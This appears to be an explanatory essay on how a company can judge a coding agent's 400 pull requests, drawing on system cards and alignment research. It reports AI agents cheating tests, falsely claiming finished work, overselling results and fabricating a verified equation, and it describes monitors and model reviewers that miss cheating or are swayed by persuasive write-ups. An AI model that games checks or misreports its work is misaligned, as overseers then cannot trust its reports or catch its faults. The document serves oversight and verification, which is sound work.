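The gym company can't wait a year for clear evidence about its overall pace. It has 400 pull requests to accept, hold or reject, and on Monday morning the engineer's first evidence about them is the agent's own report. The agent might report that every change is finished, all the tests pass, and it checked refunds against last month's bookings. She should treat each statement as a claim to check, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done, and there is some evidence that they do this more when the work is hard to check.

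### Agents' reports of their own work

The highest measured rates of cheating and false completion claims come from coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' figures showing that, on such tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Most real tasks are possible, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary work. But an open-ended goal can include an impossible part that nobody has noticed, such as fixing a reported fault that the service doesn't have.

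Serious misbehaviour seems much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the new model redid the last turn of coding sessions from the company's own staff, and an automated monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Only 0.01% reached level 3 and none reached level 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, nearly always in minor ways, such as acting as though existing work was its own.

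"Minor" here refers to direct harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives overclaimed success as an example of low-severity misbehaviour. A false statement that all the tests pass destroys no data, but it can lead the engineer to skip the check that would have found a fault.

In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In simulated coding sessions, however, it took level 3 actions more often, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence explains part of this increase. It also saw the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't; the script had copied in the known answer. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long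 runs.

The evidence that overstatement gets worse on hard-to-check work comes mostly from personal accounts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one researcher's account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the agents oversold their work mainly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check with a program. They tended to skip the trickier parts, then write a long list of what they had done that barely mentioned what they had left out. He gives no counts, and he concedes that his tasks are harder and his runs longer than most people's. When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong, an AI laboratory employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" disputed its tone but none of its particular claims.

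This rate is hard to measure because someone has to know which claims are false. Evaluators can estimate it well for work they can check, but can only guess at it for the rest.

The engineer can still make the report more useful by going through her Friday plan item by item, asking for the command and saved output behind each claim, and rerunning some of the commands herself. In Redwood Research's account, agents that had claimed to be finished typically admitted otherwise when asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions. Reading only the agent's reasoning isn't enough. In some of OpenAI's tests with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included a plan to disclose the failure, but its final answer could still present unverified work as complete.

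### Several checks with the same blind spot

Suppose a model writes the changes, a second copy writes the tests, a third reviews the code and a fourth grades it against a rubric. Each of the three checks misses 20% of serious defects. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose that 10% of serious defects are of a kind this model never recognises. Each check must then miss one-ninth of the other defects for its total to stay at 20%, and all three together miss

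0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

| Checks by the same model | Defects missed if checks are independent | Defects missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Four | 0.16% | 10.0% |

If the weekend's work contains 20 serious defects, the engineer would expect three independent checks to miss almost none, but because of the blind spot, the three checks miss about two. A fourth check by the same model hardly helps. A person who finds only half of all serious defects, including half of those in the blind spot, would cut the share missed from 10.1% to 5.1%.

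Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors are likely to be more correlated than people's because agents share weights, training data and training methods, but they don't measure the correlation. They also point out that errors can be correlated even when each piece of work is sound on its own. If ten papers conclude that a model is safe but rest on the same untested assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

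Some direct evidence suggests that what a monitor misses depends on what people tell it to look for. OpenAI removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions, one at a time, and had the monitor grade examples of that kind again. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and OpenAI's staff mainly review cases graded 3 or higher. Redwood Research also reports that model reviewers miss more cheating if nobody tells them to look for it. A persuasive write-up sometimes fooled the reviewers even when their instructions described that exact kind of cheating.

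The engineer can test her checks against the defects that people found. Suppose her colleagues found ten serious defects by hand, and two had passed all three model checks. If the checks were independent and each missed 20% of serious defects, two or more of the ten would pass all three only about 0.3% of the time. She should conclude that the checks tend to miss the same defects, and look at what the two have in common. She should also add checks that involve no model where she can, such as replaying recorded bookings.

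### Matching the evidence to the cost of a mistake

Demanding the same evidence for every change would waste time on harmless ones or let dangerous ones through. A simple rule is to accept a change when

chance of a fault × cost of the fault < value of the change

The cost of a fault includes finding and undoing it. Suppose a clearer variable name is worth $20 to the gym company and has a 1% chance of causing a fault that would cost $200 to find and reverse. The expected loss is $2, so the company should accept the change. A rewrite of the refund code might be worth $500 and have the same 1% chance of causing a fault, but that fault could cost $80,000 across the chain's 40 gyms. The expected loss is $800, so before accepting the rewrite the company needs evidence that the chance of a fault is below about 0.6%.

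The company can also reduce the loss a fault would cause. If it releases the refund code to two gyms first, and any fault shows up there before the wider release, the loss falls to about $4,000. The expected loss is then $40, and the company can accept the change for that first stage on the evidence it already has. These probabilities are rough guesses, but a large error in them often wouldn't change the decision. The variable name would still be worth accepting if the chance of a fault were 5%.

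How long the first stage should last depends on how often the fault would appear. The two gyms handle about 1,250 booking and payment attempts a week. A fault that affects one attempt in 1,000 has a 71% chance of appearing in the first week and a 99% chance within four weeks. Someone also has to notice it, so front-desk staff should know what to look for.

Undoing a change is easy only if the team prepares for it. If 30 changes go out together and bookings start to fail, finding the cause takes about five rounds of removing half the remaining candidates, and longer if two changes cause the fault together. Small separate changes are easier to reverse, though later work may depend on them, so the team should practise the reversal on a test copy. Restoring the old refund code also won't pay the members whose refunds the new code refused, and nothing can make a leaked address private again.

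### Which of the 400 to accept

Suppose reviewers have read 98 changes, including all 45 high-risk ones, and found serious defects in eight of the high-risk changes and two of the other 53. At the latter rate, the 302 unread changes probably contain about 11 more serious defects. The engineer shouldn't accept all the unread changes based only on the agent's report, but she doesn't need to read them all either.

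| Changes | Number | Decision | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for the flaw that exposed home addresses | 1 | Accept at once, on its own | An engineer reproduced the flaw on Friday's version and couldn't on the fixed one |
| New tests that leave the service itself unchanged | 39 | Accept | Each test fails when a program plants the fault it should catch |
| Clearer variable names in files the team is working on | 110 | Accept in small batches | A program confirms that only names used inside a single function changed |
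| Rewritten queries and reorganised functions | 84 | Hold | An engineer must read each one before it goes to the first two gyms |
| High-risk changes with no serious defect found | 36 | Hold | Each needs its owner's approval and a separate release |
| Changes with a serious defect | 10 | Reject | They include the query that dropped the refund rule |
| Tidying in files nobody plans to open | 120 | Reject | Reading each one costs about $30 of an engineer's time, more than it is worth |

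The company accepts 150 changes, holds 120 and rejects 130. The evidence for the 150 doesn't depend on the agent's own claims or on another model's opinion. The program that checks the names doesn't measure whether they are clearer, but a poor name is easy to fix. Most of the undiscovered defects are probably among the 84 rewrites, since a new test or a local name can hardly cause a serious defect. Reading all 84 would take at most 28 hours.

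The reviewers missed the danger of deleting the year-end accounts routine, which is one of the 36 high-risk changes. The company could still catch the mistake through the owner-approval rule, or by rehearsing the year-end close on a copy of the data. The change that stores search results and the one that removes the booking message may also both be on hold. If so, the team should test them together.

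Delaying a change can also do harm. Members' addresses would stay exposed while the company debated the security fix, so that fix goes first. Rejecting 120 harmless cleanup changes loses little, because an agent can redo one in minutes if somebody later needs to work on the file.

The engineer still makes the later checks she planned on Friday and keeps the old routines available until the last check in April.

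If the 110 name changes cause no trouble, she can check fewer of the next ones by hand. That record doesn't justify relaxing the checks on payment code. It may not apply to the same agent next month, because a provider can update the model without the team changing anything. Lyu and colleagues call this the "change nothing, change everything" effect. Newer models aren't automatically safer to leave unchecked. Kapoor and colleagues cite research, which several of them worked on, in which agents' reliability improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

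### Research with a measure

Agents have produced research results that people can reasonably rely on, provided the results can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods that stop AI models from failing in ten ways, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The team, from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, chose well-studied failures that public benchmarks measure.

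For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate program. For each benchmark, that program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

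If a model's score rose from 0.60 to 0.90 out of 1, the method closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The program combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had up to eight hours and a single attempt with no feedback, while each winning agent method was the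 best of about 150.

The project shows how to rely less on what agents say about their own work. Each agent had to write a full description of its method before seeing any result, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. The gym company could apply both rules to pull requests.

But Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating, so it was partly checking its own work. The monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and the true number could be higher. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The held-out benchmark is better evidence than this count, because a method had to change the trained model's behaviour to do well on it.

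In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time with the simulated conversations as the target. The trained model scored 65% on them, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for about 60 hours' work, but those conversations can no longer serve as an independent test of the trained model.

### Research without a measure

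Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. One of their own findings supports this, since the improvement didn't generalise when agents optimised for only one benchmark. Even for a well-understood failure, people had to supply several different measures that together captured what they wanted. People can't do that for a question that has no measure, and both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote without one were rejected.

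Asking agents to invent the measure doesn't remove the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent's measure would affect all later research that optimises for it. But the success of Chen and colleagues' agents suggests that people's time is most useful for turning part of an open question into several independent tests. If they can do that, agents can search for answers to that part cheaply, at about $4 an hour in this project.

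Evaluators can also study how well people judge work that seems to have no measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff, or tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't. If non-experts accept 30% of the answers that experts know to be wrong, evaluators have at least a rough warning that people may also accept wrong answers to questions where nobody is an expert.

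Data from ordinary research work give less support for leaving agents alone. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering.

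Some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, since people also step in to save time or because they have changed their mind. But a model decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge. The figures therefore give little support for trusting an agent to work unsupervised on an open-ended goal all weekend.

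### The comparison with human work

The cautious position is that nobody should rely on work they can't verify. The strongest case for it comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who apply it to research into whether advanced AI is safe. In most fields, later experiments or practical failures expose mistakes. But if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system, the discovery may come too late. Agents trained on approval from people or a model judge can also learn to make the errors that their reviewers miss.

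The opposite position is that people routinely accept each other's work on similar evidence. Companies merge code after a quick read and follow legal advice they can't check. Reviewers are unreliable judges of human work too. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human code that their projects had already merged. Whole fields have also shared a mistake, and Bowkis and colleagues themselves give the example of 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. A company that refused all work it couldn't verify would have to refuse most of what its senior staff produce.

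Comparing an agent to a new employee is reasonable for work that the company can easily reverse. If it would accept a new employee's refactored function after one colleague had read it and the tests had passed, it can accept an agent's on the same terms.

The case for relying on a result is weaker when it rests on signs of competence that are less informative coming from an agent. A careful, detailed write-up from an engineer is some evidence of careful work, because it takes effort to write and she will be held accountable for it. An agent can produce the same write-up in seconds whether or not it did the work. A Redwood Research author says he would consider a colleague who behaved like his agents pathologically dishonest, although he accepts that traits that go together in people may not go together in AI.

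An agent can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. An engineer who misunderstands refunds might write three faulty changes before a colleague catches the error, whereas an agent can repeat it in 50 places over a weekend. Agents can make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, too. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent builds a test for deceptive behavior in a model, but gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

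In other ways, agents are easier to check than people. The gym company can give its agent the same refund problem 100 times, plant faults to see whether it reports them, and keep a complete record of its commands. Employees wouldn't tolerate this much checking. These checks may give the company better evidence about the agent's routine work than it has about its staff's. When the company can neither test nor reverse a decision, it should have someone who understands the problem work out an answer without seeing the agent's.
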